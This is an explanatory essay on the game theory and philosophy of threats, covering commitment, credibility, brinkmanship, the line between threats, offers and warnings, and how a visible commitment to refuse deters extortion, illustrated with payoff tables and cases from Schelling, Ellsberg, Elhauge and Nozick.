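# Threats, the commitment not to comply with them, and the case against making them

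## How a threat works

A threat is an attempt to change what someone does by making harm the consequence of refusal. Kidnappers make threats when they demand a ransom, and so do governments when they tell a neighbour that an invasion will mean war. The threatener makes a demand, and the target either complies by doing what the threatener wants or refuses. People often use the word "threat" for almost any unwelcome statement about the future. Under a narrower definition, a demand is a threat only if the target would have done better by visibly committing beforehand to refuse.

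Much of the theory dates from the late 1950s, when a few economists applied game theory to nuclear deterrence. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, took his examples from taxi drivers, racketeers and his own small children as well as from generals. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed version of a lecture from March 1959, treated both blackmail and deterrence as coercion. Both men worked on the problem that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, with nothing left to gain by it once the target has refused. A target who notices this has little reason to believe the threat.

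### A threat in numbers

Take a single encounter between two parties. The threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target complies or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it. (*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on the conditions that make extortion feasible, has the same order of moves.) Four outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
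|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | 10 | -10 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener carries it out | -5 | -50 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for each party, as that party judges it. Zero is the situation in which nobody threatens anything. The payoffs also cover gambles, so a sure loss of 10 is as bad as an even chance of losing 20. The threatener wants something from the target that would raise its own payoff by 10 and lower the target's by 10. Carrying out the threat would lower the target's payoff by 50 and the threatener's by 5.

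Working backwards from the last move shows what the two parties will do. A party's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other party does. If the target refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat and get -5, or drop it and get 0, so its best response is to drop it. The target can predict this, so it is choosing between complying, which gives it -10, and refusing, which gives it 0, and it refuses. The threatener can predict the refusal, and so sees that making the threat will gain it nothing. The threat is empty, even though the harm would be five times as bad for the target as complying. Raising the harm from 50 to 5,000 would change nothing, because the target doesn't expect to suffer it.

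Now suppose that, before the target answers, the threatener makes itself unable to drop the threat, and the target sees this. The last row of the table no longer applies. The target now gets -50 if it refuses and -10 if it complies, so it complies and the threatener collects its 10. Nobody suffers the harm, and the threatener has gained by having fewer options. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A commitment is the act of binding oneself in advance to an action one might later prefer not to take. A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out.

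A threat can be believable even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. If the threatener stood to lose 500 instead of 5 by carrying out the threat, a fully committed threatener would still get its 10, because the target would still be comparing -10 with -50. Luce and Raiffa, two game theorists of the 1950s, held that a believable threat must hurt the target more, and Schelling rejected that view. Slantchev (2014) also sets out to disprove it in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes.

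The threatener's own loss from carrying out the threat does matter if the threat might fail. It can fail because the target never receives the message or because the threatener has misjudged what the target cares about. With a loss of 5, a committed threat is worth making if its chance of failure is below two in three. With a loss of 500, that chance has to be below about 2 percent. Schelling conceded that allowing for such mistakes brings the theory somewhat closer to the ordinary intuition.

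### What makes a threat credible

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a victim believe a threat. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it will lose if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational. He said the surest way to appear irrational is to be irrational, and gave Hitler as an example. He gave the lecture in Boston as part of a series called "The Art of Coercion", according to *Decision Theory*, a list of papers on his website. Another lecture in the series was titled "The Political Uses of Madness".

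#### Binding devices

Schelling's clearest illustration of binding is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the house for $16,000. Telling the seller he won't pay more is no use, because the seller knows it is untrue. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than he is willing to pay, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

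The same illustration shows that such devices are weak when somebody can undo the commitment, because the target then has a reason to look for that person. Here, the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Threateners have tried to close this gap by giving up control of the decision. Slantchev describes two methods. One is a machine that retaliates automatically, which makes the threat fully credible but means a false alarm could also trigger it. The other is delegation to an agent who is less averse to the consequences of carrying out the threat. Cold War proposals to give West Germany control of NATO nuclear weapons followed this approach, because Germans were thought readier than Americans to use them against an invading Soviet army. Both methods require the target to know about the commitment. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday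 device without telling the Americans, so the device can still go off but cannot deter them.

A forfeit, a stake the threatener loses by dropping the threat, is a weaker form of binding. In the example, dropping the threat after a refusal saves the threatener 5. If the forfeit is worth more than 5, the threatener's best response to a refusal is to carry out the threat, so the target should comply.

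#### Reputation

For most threateners, the stake is their reputation. Suppose a threatener faces a line of similar targets and would lose the next 10 by being seen to back down now. It then has good reason to spend 5 on punishing the present target. In Schelling's account, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen because the company has later claims to think about.

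Reputation can make a threat believable only if later targets can see both the demand and what followed, so secrecy weakens its effect. A threatener who will never make another threat has no reputation to protect. Reputation also works better when a large threat is divided into smaller ones. A donor government that threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds may not be believed, because ending aid would hurt both sides so much. If it threatens a small cut for each small misuse, it can carry out the first one or two with little harm to itself and be believed about the rest.

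#### Risks left partly to chance

A threat can work even if the punishment is uncertain. Suppose complying means a sure loss of 10, while refusing brings the harm of 50 with some probability and otherwise nothing. Any probability above one in five is enough to make the target comply. In Schelling's general formula, the smallest sufficient probability is the loss the target avoids if it refuses and goes unpunished, divided by the harm of the punishment.

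Scaling the threat down like this reduces the threatener's loss if the threat fails. At a one-in-five chance, that loss averages 1 instead of 5. The threat is then worth making even if the chance of failure is as high as 90 percent.

When a threatener says only that it might punish, the outcome has to be partly outside its control. If it can choose later whether to punish, the target can guess what it will choose when the time comes, and the threat is no more credible than before. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one tells the other to row or he will tip the boat over and drown them both, the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, he is more persuasive, because he no longer fully controls whether it does.

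Schelling interpreted the nuclear confrontations of his day in this way. Neither superpower could credibly threaten all-out war over a minor dispute, but either could take steps that made an unintended war somewhat more likely, such as sending troops into a contested area, and then leave the other to end the danger by withdrawing. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk that one does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip while trying not to and drag down anyone roped to him.

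Brinkmanship has two difficulties. The danger begins before the target has had time to comply, so the threatener runs some of the risk even when the threat succeeds. The strategy also assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war between great powers, as one contributor notes in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, an exchange among scholars of international security. If leaders keep control of events until the end, brinkmanship adds little danger, and a target who knows this can refuse to comply.

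#### Anger

Anger may be enough to make someone Ellsberg's irrational threatener, without madness or pretence. In *Credible Threats*, a working draft, the economists Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) try to specify when it is, starting with a game over $20. The first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept, which leaves her with $17 and him with $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. On the usual backward reasoning, he would accept because he prefers $3 to nothing, so she grabs, and any threat he made beforehand makes no difference.

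The draft adds frustration, defined as the gap between what a person expected to get and the best he can still get. A frustrated person wants to hurt the other player, and the model writes this as

utility = own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where θ (theta) stands for how strongly the person is given to anger. If the second player expected her to share, he expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him and punishing is worth 0. He punishes if θ is larger than 3/170, or roughly 0.018. If he expected her to grab all along, he feels no frustration and takes the $3.

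A threat matters here because it changes expectations. Suppose he says that he will punish a grab, she believes him, and he believes that she does. He now expects $13, so if she grabs anyway, he is angrier than if he had said nothing. Making the threat has made it credible, because he may now be angry enough to carry it out.

The same formula applies to the example in the table. A threatener who counted on compliance expected 10 and, after a refusal, can get at most 0. Dropping the threat is worth 0 and carrying it out is worth -5 + 500θ, so the threatener does better by carrying it out if θ exceeds 0.01. Even a mild temper would therefore be enough, provided that the threatener expected the target to give in. A threatener who foresaw the refusal has no frustration to act on and drops the threat, as the cold-blooded one does.

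The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, an earlier draft of the same work, describe an experiment with 294 participants in 16 sessions. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a message. According to the 2025 draft, threats changed what players said they expected to happen and deterred first players from grabbing, and costly punishment became more common. However, punishing cost these participants only $1 to $5, far less than carrying out a threat that would ruin the person who made it. Not all experiments agree, either. The 2019 draft cites a 2004 study by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which the conditions for carrying out a threat were met five times and only one participant followed through, though five cases are too few to settle much.

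Ellsberg doubted that logic alone could determine whether a threat would work, and he concluded that successful blackmail was an art. What matters is how each party sees the payoffs, and each has to guess how the other sees them.

### Deterring, compelling and promising

A deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from starting something, and a compellent threat is meant to make it do something or stop doing something. The numbers in the table fit either case, since complying can mean handing over 10 or giving up a plan worth 10. In practice, deterring is usually easier, which Schelling explained by who has to move. A driver who parks across a road has already done his part, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car out of his way has to arrange things so that he will hit it unless it moves, which is much harder to make believable.

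Compellent threats therefore often take the form of a punishment that has already begun and will go on until the target gives in. They also need a deadline, as Slantchev points out, because a target without one can stall until it has what it wanted. A deterrent threat needs no deadline, but an opponent can get around it in small steps. His example is the defence of Western Europe, where the Soviet Union might have sent military advisers, then a few tank brigades for training purposes, and then blocked a road to West Berlin, with no step large enough to count as an invasion. American troops were stationed in Europe partly to address this problem. The Soviet army could not have gone far without killing large numbers of them, and no American government could easily have stayed out after that.

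Promises can also influence behaviour and also need commitment, but in Schelling's analysis a promise is costly when it succeeds, whereas a threat is costly when it fails. Suppose the payoffs in the table are dollars and the threatener tries to buy the target's compliance. The target loses 10 by complying and will want at least 10 in return, which is everything the threatener stands to gain, so no deal would benefit both. A successful threat gets the threatener the same 10 for only the effort of making it believable. Promising more than necessary also wastes money, but threatening a harm of 50 when 11 would have been enough wastes nothing if the threat succeeds.

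Threats still depend on an implied promise that paying will avert the harm. Choosing -10 over -50 makes sense for the target only if the threatener keeps that promise. A target who expects the threatener to take the 10 and strike anyway, or to come back next week with the same demand, has much less reason to pay. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

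## How to tell a threat from an offer or a warning

A threat looks rather like a sale, because it carries an implied promise that complying will avert the harm. A kidnapper sells a prisoner's freedom and a baker sells bread, and in both cases the buyer would rather pay than go without. *Factors of extortion scenarios* even calls the payoffs of extortion and bargaining equivalent. Once someone has made a threat, both sides do better by settling than by letting the harm happen, just as both sides of a trade do better by trading. You therefore can't tell from the payoffs that remain at that point whether the demand is extortion or business.

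Wording is not much help in identifying a threat. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* describes friends who can't agree on a film. The one losing the vote says, "I'm going home." He is making a threat if he would stay for a different film, but only announcing a plan if he has just remembered that he left the oven on.

### The precommitment test

One way around these problems is to use the narrower definition from the previous section and ask whether the target would have done better by visibly committing beforehand to refuse. This is the precommitment test. Let C be the target's payoff from complying. Let R be its payoff when the other side knows from the start that the target will refuse, and does whatever is then best for itself. The demand is a threat if

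R > C.

R is the target's payoff when the threatener knows, before binding itself, that the target will refuse. In the example from the previous section, R is 0, because a threatener who knew this would have no reason to make the threat. R is not the -50 that the target gets from refusing a threatener that has already bound itself.

| Case | Complying (C) | Known refusal (R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
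| A threatener demands 10 and threatens a harm of 50 | -10 | 0 | Threat |
| A seller asks 10 for a good worth 15 to the buyer and 5 to the seller | 5 | 0 | Offer |
| A bank asks for an overdue 10 and will otherwise repossess a house worth 50 to the borrower | -10 | -50 | Warning |

The buyer gains 5 by buying and gets nothing if he has visibly committed never to buy. The commitment loses him 5, so the seller is making an offer. In the mortgage case, suppose the bank would gain 8 by repossessing and selling the house, and nothing by letting the debt go. It will then repossess from any borrower who doesn't pay, even one who announced years ago that he never would. His commitment loses him the house, and the bank's letter is a warning, a statement of what the bank would do anyway in its own interest.

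The test seems to have circulated mainly in online discussions of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A commenter on the online essay *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* explained it by asking whom one would like to attract. He wanted threateners to pick somebody else and traders to pick him. A reputation for refusing drives both away, so it helps him avoid threats but also loses him trades.

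The inequality separates threats from everything else, but it doesn't separate offers from warnings, because R is smaller than C in both. The buyer is better off than if the seller had stayed away, whereas the borrower loses something whichever way he answers. Telling offers from warnings therefore takes a comparison with a third outcome, and harder cases show that the test itself needs one too.

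### Rival definitions

#### The harm is costly to the threatener

Game theorists often define a threat as a statement that you will respond to some act in a way that hurts both the other party and yourself. The running example fits this definition because the threatener loses 5 by carrying out the threat, while the bank isn't making a threat in this sense because it gains by repossessing.

This definition goes wrong when the threatener bears the cost before carrying out the threat. Suppose an extortionist has to spend 3 on travelling to a shop. Once he is there, he would gain 1 from smashing the windows after a refusal, because he enjoys it, so under this definition he is only giving a warning. But if he had known that the shopkeeper would refuse, he would have stayed at home, since the trip would have left him 2 worse off. The shopkeeper therefore does better by visibly committing to refuse,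 so the demand is a threat under the precommitment test.

#### Nobody would do the harm to someone who ignores it

Another contributor to the *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* discussion suggested comparing the demand with what the person making it would do if they believed the target didn't respond to incentives. For example, a passer-by might find a child drowning in a pond and ask for $1,000 to pull her out. By this test, his demand is blackmail if he would have rescued her with no prospect of payment, and trade if he would have walked on.

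The contributor noticed an ugly consequence of this. Because the callous man counts as offering a service while the decent man counts as an extortionist, anyone who plans to make demands has a reason to become callous first, or even sadistic. One can reply that he wouldn't have changed himself unless he expected people to pay, but he can anticipate that reply too. Another objection in the same discussion was that "someone who doesn't respond to incentives" isn't well defined. Such a person might hand over $1,000 to everybody or to nobody, and the comparison gives a different result in each case.

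Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, avoids the second problem by changing what the other side can do instead of what it believes about the target. He calls a threat contrived if the other side would not have taken the threatened action had it been unable to make any threat. If it would have taken the action anyway, the statement is an uncontrived warning.

Elhauge, a law professor, starts by asking when courts should enforce a change to a contract that one side accepted under pressure. Suppose a supplier says it will stop delivering unless the customer pays more. If another buyer has offered so much that the supplier would rather break the contract and pay damages, the supplier is giving a warning. A rule against giving it would hurt both sides, because the supplier would break the contract, which both like less than continuing at the higher price. If the supplier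 would have kept delivering at the old price, the threat is contrived, and the customer would be better off if the supplier couldn't make it.

Elhauge's main public example is Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The health reform of 2010 offered states new money to expand the programme. States that declined would also lose the Medicaid money they already received, but the Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2012. Elhauge infers that Congress preferred an expanded programme to the existing one, and the existing one to no Medicaid. If a state had been certain to refuse, Congress would have left its existing money alone, so the threat to remove it was contrived. Withholding the new money was not contrived, because Congress did not want to give it out without the expansion. Elhauge saw no movement in Congress to abolish Medicaid after the ruling,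 even though Congress had become more conservative, which is some evidence for this reading of what Congress wanted.

A contrived threat can still be credible, because anger or concern for reputation may lead the person who made it to carry it out.

According to Elhauge, Schelling counts a statement as a warning if the speaker, just before making it, would have found the action to be in her own interest. But a threatener can make a threat count as a warning under this standard by first putting up a large enough forfeit, which she loses if she doesn't act. Elhauge instead asks what would have happened in a world without threats, where nobody would have put up the forfeit. In the precommitment test, "beforehand" must likewise mean before the threatener bound herself, or every well-prepared threat would pass as a warning.

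Elhauge's definition and the precommitment test usually agree, but not always. Suppose the bank, if it couldn't make threats, would take the borrower's car, which is worth 5 to him, and leave him the house. It now demands 3 and says that it will otherwise take the house. The threat to the house is contrived, so Elhauge's definition counts the proposal as a threat. The precommitment test does not, because a borrower who had visibly committed to refuse would have lost the car, which is worse than paying 3. The philosopher Robert Nozick would have classed such a proposal as an offer. Elhauge thinks this is a mistake, because if the borrower preferred paying to losing the car, the bank could have mentioned the car and collected its 3. Mentioning the house instead suggests that the bank doubted he had that preference. Elhauge's point is a good one for a court, which has to guess at the borrower's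 preferences. But the precommitment test is more useful to a borrower who knows his own preferences and is choosing a policy, because committing to refuse would leave him 2 worse off than paying.

#### The harm is aimed at what the target dislikes

On a third definition, also from online discussion, someone makes a threat when they choose an action because the target would hate it. Running a road through someone's house is a threat if the builder would have gone around the house had the owner not cared about it, but not if the builder chose that route because it was the cheapest.

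This is partly right. In the running example, the harm of 50 is useful to the threatener only because the target wants to avoid it. But motives are hard to observe, and plenty of ordinary bargaining also works by doing what the other party dislikes. A worker who walks out over low pay does so partly because it will hurt the employer.

#### A threat changes the game

In Schiller's own proposal, which comes from the philosophy of language, a threat tries to make the listener accept that the game has changed. Suppose two people both want the last slice of pizza. At first, the one standing next to the box can simply take it. When the other says she will punch him if he does, she is trying to make him accept that they are now playing a game in which taking the slice leads to a punch. A warning reports a feature that the game had all along. If someone is about to step onto a rope bridge and a person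 on the far side shouts that it will break, the shout reports a weakness that was already there.

Schiller allows that threats and warnings may overlap, and they do. In either case, the listener learns of a bad consequence and often can't tell whether the speaker has just created it. Schiller also says that a sadist makes an especially credible threat because he would enjoy the violence. But under the precommitment test, a sadist who would attack even someone he knew would refuse to comply isn't making a threat.

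### Cases that strain the test

#### The robber who would gladly kill

"Your money or your life" is the standard example of a threat, and for most robbers the test gives the expected result. A robber who fears a murder charge would leave a victim alone if the victim were certain to refuse, so R is 0. Handing over the wallet costs the victim 10, so the demand is a threat.

Now suppose a robber would gladly kill. Being handed the wallet is worth 10 to him, shooting the victim and taking it is worth 8 because it leaves no witness, and walking away is worth 0. If he knows the victim will refuse, he shoots. With the harm again set at 50, the victim gets -50 by committing to refuse and -10 by complying, so the robber is giving a warning. The victim is better off for hearing it, because the robber would shoot a victim who couldn't hear him.

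Few people would accept this as a definition of "threat", but it is correct as advice, because a policy of refusal would not have protected this victim. The more serious difficulty is that a target that refuses only threats in the strict sense has to guess which robber it has met. Both robbers use the same words and carry the same gun, and the one who is bluffing has every reason to imitate the one who isn't.

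#### Haggling

In the table, the sale at 10 is an offer only if "refusing" means refusing to buy at all. Suppose the buyer had visibly committed never to pay more than 6. The good is worth 5 to the seller, so the seller would have accepted 6, and the buyer would have gained 9 instead of 5. If "refusing" means following that policy, R is greater than C and the seller's price of 10 is a threat.

The seller could make the same complaint. It would have gained 9 by visibly committing never to take less than 14, so the buyer's refusal to pay more than 10 is also a threat. Whenever there is a gain to divide, each side would do better if it could commit first to taking most of it.

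#### "I reject any offer below half"

The simplest version of this problem is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 10, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Suppose the responder announces beforehand that he will reject any offer below half. A proposer who goes along with this gets 5. If the proposer had visibly committed to offering 1 before the responder said anything, the responder's best reply would have been to accept, leaving the proposer with 9. The announcement is a threat because the proposer gets less by going along with it than he would have by committing first.

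The rival definitions do no better here. A responder who turns down an offer of 1 loses 1, would gain nothing by refusing if he knew that the proposer would ignore him, and refuses because the proposer will dislike it. Practical rules for classifying real messages have the same problem. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) includes a rule for labelling messages between driving agents based on language models. Under that rule, merely mentioning what will happen if the talks fail is not a threat, but using it as leverage to make the other side concede is. Announcing that one will reject any offer below half uses the failure of the talks as leverage, so the rule counts the announcement as a threat.

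Yet most people think a responder who insists on an equal split is defending himself against a bad deal. A softer policy of rejecting low offers just often enough to make them unprofitable meets the same objection, because it also works by destroying value that both players want.

#### "I ignore all threats"

The most awkward case for the test is the policy it is supposed to recommend, which is to ignore all threats. Suppose the target in the running example announces this policy to change what the threatener does. If the threatener goes along and makes no threat, it gets 0. If the threatener had visibly committed first, the target would have complied and the threatener would have got 10. The announcement is therefore a threat by the same inequality that made the original demand one.

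A comment on the online post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that the target and the threatener seem to face the same decision about whether to let their own policy depend on the other's. Each does best if it ignores the other and the other adapts. We can't tell from the inequality which of them ought to adapt, so we need some further fact about the situation before we can call one side the threatener.

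### What "worse off" is measured against

The obvious candidate for that further fact is a baseline, the outcome against which we measure "better off" and "worse off". In the ultimatum game, a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, which is what he would have had if the two players had never met. The threatener in the running example would leave the target far worse off than if they had never met.

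*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* starts from a baseline of this sort, which it calls the default. By the time the target has to decide, the blackmailer has already made his demand, so the essay asks why a default that is no longer possible should affect the decision. Yet without the default, leaving someone's car in one piece would look like a charitable gift. The essay tentatively suggests that "blackmail" may just be how it feels when one's mind has already decided against cooperating. In that case, advice not to give in to blackmail relies almost entirely on intuition. Contributors replied that a policy of refusal can bring about the default, unlike an outcome such as money falling from the sky, because the blackmailer would not have made the demand if the target had convincingly committed to refuse.

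Philosophers came to use baselines through the study of coercion. Before 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the mainstream view identified coercion with force or violence and threats of them. That year, Nozick's essay "Coercion" shifted attention to how a proposal changes the target's prospects. Most philosophical work since then has kept that focus, as *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out, so philosophers have needed a baseline to measure the change from.

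#### No interaction

The first candidate is what the target would have had if the other party had stayed away. Adding it to the precommitment test gives a stricter rule, under which a demand is a threat if R > C and carrying out the threatened action would leave the target worse off than if the other party had stayed away. This rule does not count the bargaining cases as threats, because a buyer who walks out leaves the seller where it was, and a responder who rejects a low offer does the same to the proposer. A target who ignores threats also takes nothing from the threatener, who ends up with -5 only by choosing to carry out the threat.

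The rule can't distinguish a responder who commits to rejecting anything below 9 out of 10 from one who asks for half, because neither leaves the proposer worse off than if they had never met. Telling them apart requires a view about what a fair split is.

It is also unclear from what moment we should imagine the other party staying away. If the bank had stayed away from the beginning, the borrower would never have had the house, but if it had stayed away only since last month, he would have kept the house and paid nothing. People who have dealt with each other for years can usually find a starting date that makes the other side the aggressor. Another problem is that under this test, the rescuer at the pond is still a trader even if he would have saved the child for nothing, because the child would have drowned if he had never come by.

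The baseline can't replace the test, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* cites Michael Gorr's case in which Jones, a man who strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, hears Smith propose to change his habits for a fee. Jones would be happier if Smith weren't there, so the proposal looks coercive when measured only against Smith's absence, and Gorr's account counts it as coercive. But Smith likes television and would watch it whether or not Jones was willing to pay, so Jones would gain nothing by committing to refuse.

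#### The expected course of events

Nozick's baseline was the expected course of events. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that "expected" can mean what normally happens or what morality requires. These usually coincide. Shooting people who keep their wallets, for example, is both rare and wrong. They differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since the owner should not be beating or owning anyone. Nozick used whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave would rather have what morality requires, so Nozick concluded that the owner is threatening him.

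The precommitment test gives the other answer, because a slave who had committed to refuse would be beaten as usual and so would gain nothing from the commitment. This is the same as the case of the willing killer, except that the violence is routine. Any baseline built on what normally happens has the same weakness, because someone who does enough harm for long enough can make it normal and then demand something in return for stopping.

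It can also make the opposite mistake and count an offer as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from a university ethics course, gives an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were used to being, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, a "subtraction baseline", leaves the proposer's own contribution out of the comparison and so comes close to the no-interaction baseline.

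Elhauge adds that we have to specify when the expectation was formed. Nozick sometimes uses what the target expected before hearing the threat as the baseline. Nearly everyone with a contract expects the other side to keep it, so by that measure nearly every announcement of a breach is a threat, even one from the supplier who really was about to leave. Elhauge prefers to predict what would have happened if no threat had been possible. This makes the distinction purely factual, but the facts are often hard to establish because a threatener will say that it was going to act anyway.

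#### What the parties owe each other

A moral baseline gives the intuitive answer in all the cases where a predictive baseline fails. The willing killer owes his victim her life, the slave owner owes the slave his freedom, and a passer-by who can save a child at no risk ought to do so without asking for $1,000. A moral baseline also explains why an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing an employee, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not. Kiener reports that defenders of moral baselines rely on pairs like this one.

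The drawback of this account is that one must settle what people owe each other before one can identify a threat. Kiener lists the complaints: the account makes the concept of coercion redundant, it is circular, and it gets the order of explanation backwards. If a demand is a threat because it is wrong, one can't also say that it is wrong because it is a threat. Critics also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting quite properly and is still coercing the gunman. In many disputes, the parties also disagree about what they owe each other. When firefighters strike, the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public. Similarly, whether a tax demand is a threat will depend on whether one thinks the tax is due.

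Elhauge also objects to the moral baseline on practical grounds. That baseline makes a difference only when the threatened act would have happened anyway, because a predictive baseline already covers the other cases. If the act would have happened anyway, forbidding the warning leaves the wrong to occur and removes the chance of a bargain that both sides would have preferred. If the penalty for the wrong is too low, Elhauge would raise it. His argument concerns otherwise lawful acts and assumes that the other party's intentions are fixed. It is much weaker against someone who can make himself willing to do harm because he expects people to pay him not to.

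Some proposals are objectionable without being threats by any of these baselines. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother will have sex with him. The offer leaves her no worse off than if he had stayed away, and a commitment to refuse would leave her child untreated. Feinberg held that the offer is still coercive, because it leaves her no acceptable alternative.

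Alan Wertheimer favoured a moral baseline but held that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. That seems the best way to handle the willing killer. He owes his victim her life, and we need to know that to decide whether he is to blame or whether a promise he extracts from her is binding. Whether her visible commitment to refuse will keep him away depends instead on what he will do when he learns of it, and he will shoot her.

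## How a commitment to refuse removes the reason to threaten

The willing killer shoots even a victim who has committed to refuse, because he gains by shooting her. Most threateners, by contrast, would lose something by carrying out their threat, and they make it only because they expect the target to comply. If they know in advance that the target will refuse, they can only lose by making the threat.

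### From commitment to deterrence

In the running example, the target first commits to refusing, whatever the threatener does. The threatener learns of this before it has bound itself to anything. If it binds itself and makes the threat, the target will refuse, and the threatener will have to carry out the threat and get -5. If it stays away, it will get 0. So it stays away, and the target also gets 0, which is 10 better than complying. The size of the harm to the target doesn't affect this comparison, so threatening something worse wouldn't help.

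A commitment to refuse can deter a threat only if the target makes it before the threatener has bound itself to carry the threat out. After that, the commitment just guarantees that the target gets -50. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. The threatener also has to know about the commitment, because a secret vow to refuse, like the secret doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, deters no one.

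Belief is a matter of degree. If the threatener thinks that the target will refuse with probability q, a binding threat is worth

10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q,

which is positive as long as q is below two thirds. The target therefore doesn't have to convince the threatener completely. In general, if the threatener gains g from compliance and loses c by carrying out the threat, the threat pays while q is below g/(g + c). The same limit applies to threats that fail by mistake, so a threatener that keeps meeting stubborn targets has the same reason to look for cheaper threats.

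Finally, the threatener has to respond to incentives, and the -5 has to be its whole payoff from a refusal. A sadist who enjoys doing the harm may get more than 0 from a refusal. A threatener who punishes one refuser in public, and so frightens several others into paying, may also get more than 0.

### Refusers and compliers in a crowd

Threateners often face many possible targets and can't tell which would refuse. Suppose an extortionist can threaten either all 100 shopkeepers in a town or none of them, and has to carry out the threat against everyone who refuses. His payoffs from each shopkeeper are the same as in the running example.

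| Shopkeepers who would refuse | Gain from those who comply | Loss from those who refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 66 | 340 | 330 | 10 |
| 67 | 330 | 335 | -5 |
| 80 | 200 | 400 | -200 |

Threatening the shopkeepers is profitable only if fewer than two thirds of them would refuse to pay. If 67 of the 100 would refuse, the extortionist makes no threats, so the refusers protect the 33 who would have paid as well as themselves.

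Compliers give the extortionist more reason to threaten. If one of the 67 refusers becomes willing to pay, threatening the town yields a profit of 10, so the extortionist does it. The remaining 66 refusers lose 50 each and the 34 compliers lose 10 each, for a total of 3,640. Even when threats are already profitable, each new complier adds 15 to the extortionist's profit, because he gains 10 and no longer spends 5 on a punishment. That makes it more likely that he will return or that someone else will start making threats.

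A selfish shopkeeper nevertheless has little reason to join the refusers. If exactly 66 of the other 99 would refuse, his refusal prevents the threats and saves him 10. If fewer would, the threats come anyway and refusing costs him an extra 40. If more would, his choice makes no difference. He should therefore refuse only if he thinks the first case is more than four times as likely as the second. A rule requiring every shopkeeper to refuse would remove this problem, which is part of the case for laws against paying ransoms.

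If the extortionist can identify the refusers, however, he will threaten only the others. Each refuser then gets the full benefit of his own policy, and the compliers lose the protection they had when he couldn't tell the two groups apart, so compliers have a good reason to pose as refusers. Anyone can easily put a sign in the window saying "We never pay", so the sign shouldn't convince anyone by itself.

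### What makes a refusal credible

#### Binding devices

Targets can bind themselves with the same devices as threateners, but they need stronger versions. Once the threatener has bound itself, refusing leaves the target 40 worse off than complying, so the target will stick to its refusal only if it would forfeit more than 40 by giving in. A forfeit of a little over 5 is enough to bind the threatener.

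If the device deters the threat, the target never has to choose between suffering the harm and paying the forfeit. If a threat comes anyway, both sides will want to undo the commitment, as the seller did in Schelling's house sale. The target would offer up to 40 for its release, and the threatener, who gets 10 from compliance and -5 from refusal, could add up to 15. A target that wants its refusal to hold must therefore give nobody the power to release it, or give that power to someone who won't take the money. It can also give up the means of complying, as a shopkeeper does by keeping his savings in an account he can't draw on at short notice.

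#### Reputation

A target that expects many threats might refuse the first few to discourage the rest. This sounds like common sense, but the economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that ordinary game theory seems to rule it out. His example was a chain store with branches in a number of towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to set up in competition, and the store decides whether to accept the rival or fight it, for instance by cutting prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs in each town like this, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1:

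| Outcome | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | a |
| The rival enters and the store accepts it | b | 0 |
| The rival enters and the store fights | b − 1 | -1 |

In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it accepts the rival there. In the second-to-last town, a fight would be costly and couldn't change what happens in the last, so the store accepts that rival too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all the rivals enter and the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he didn't expect sensible people to behave that way, even if they understood the argument.

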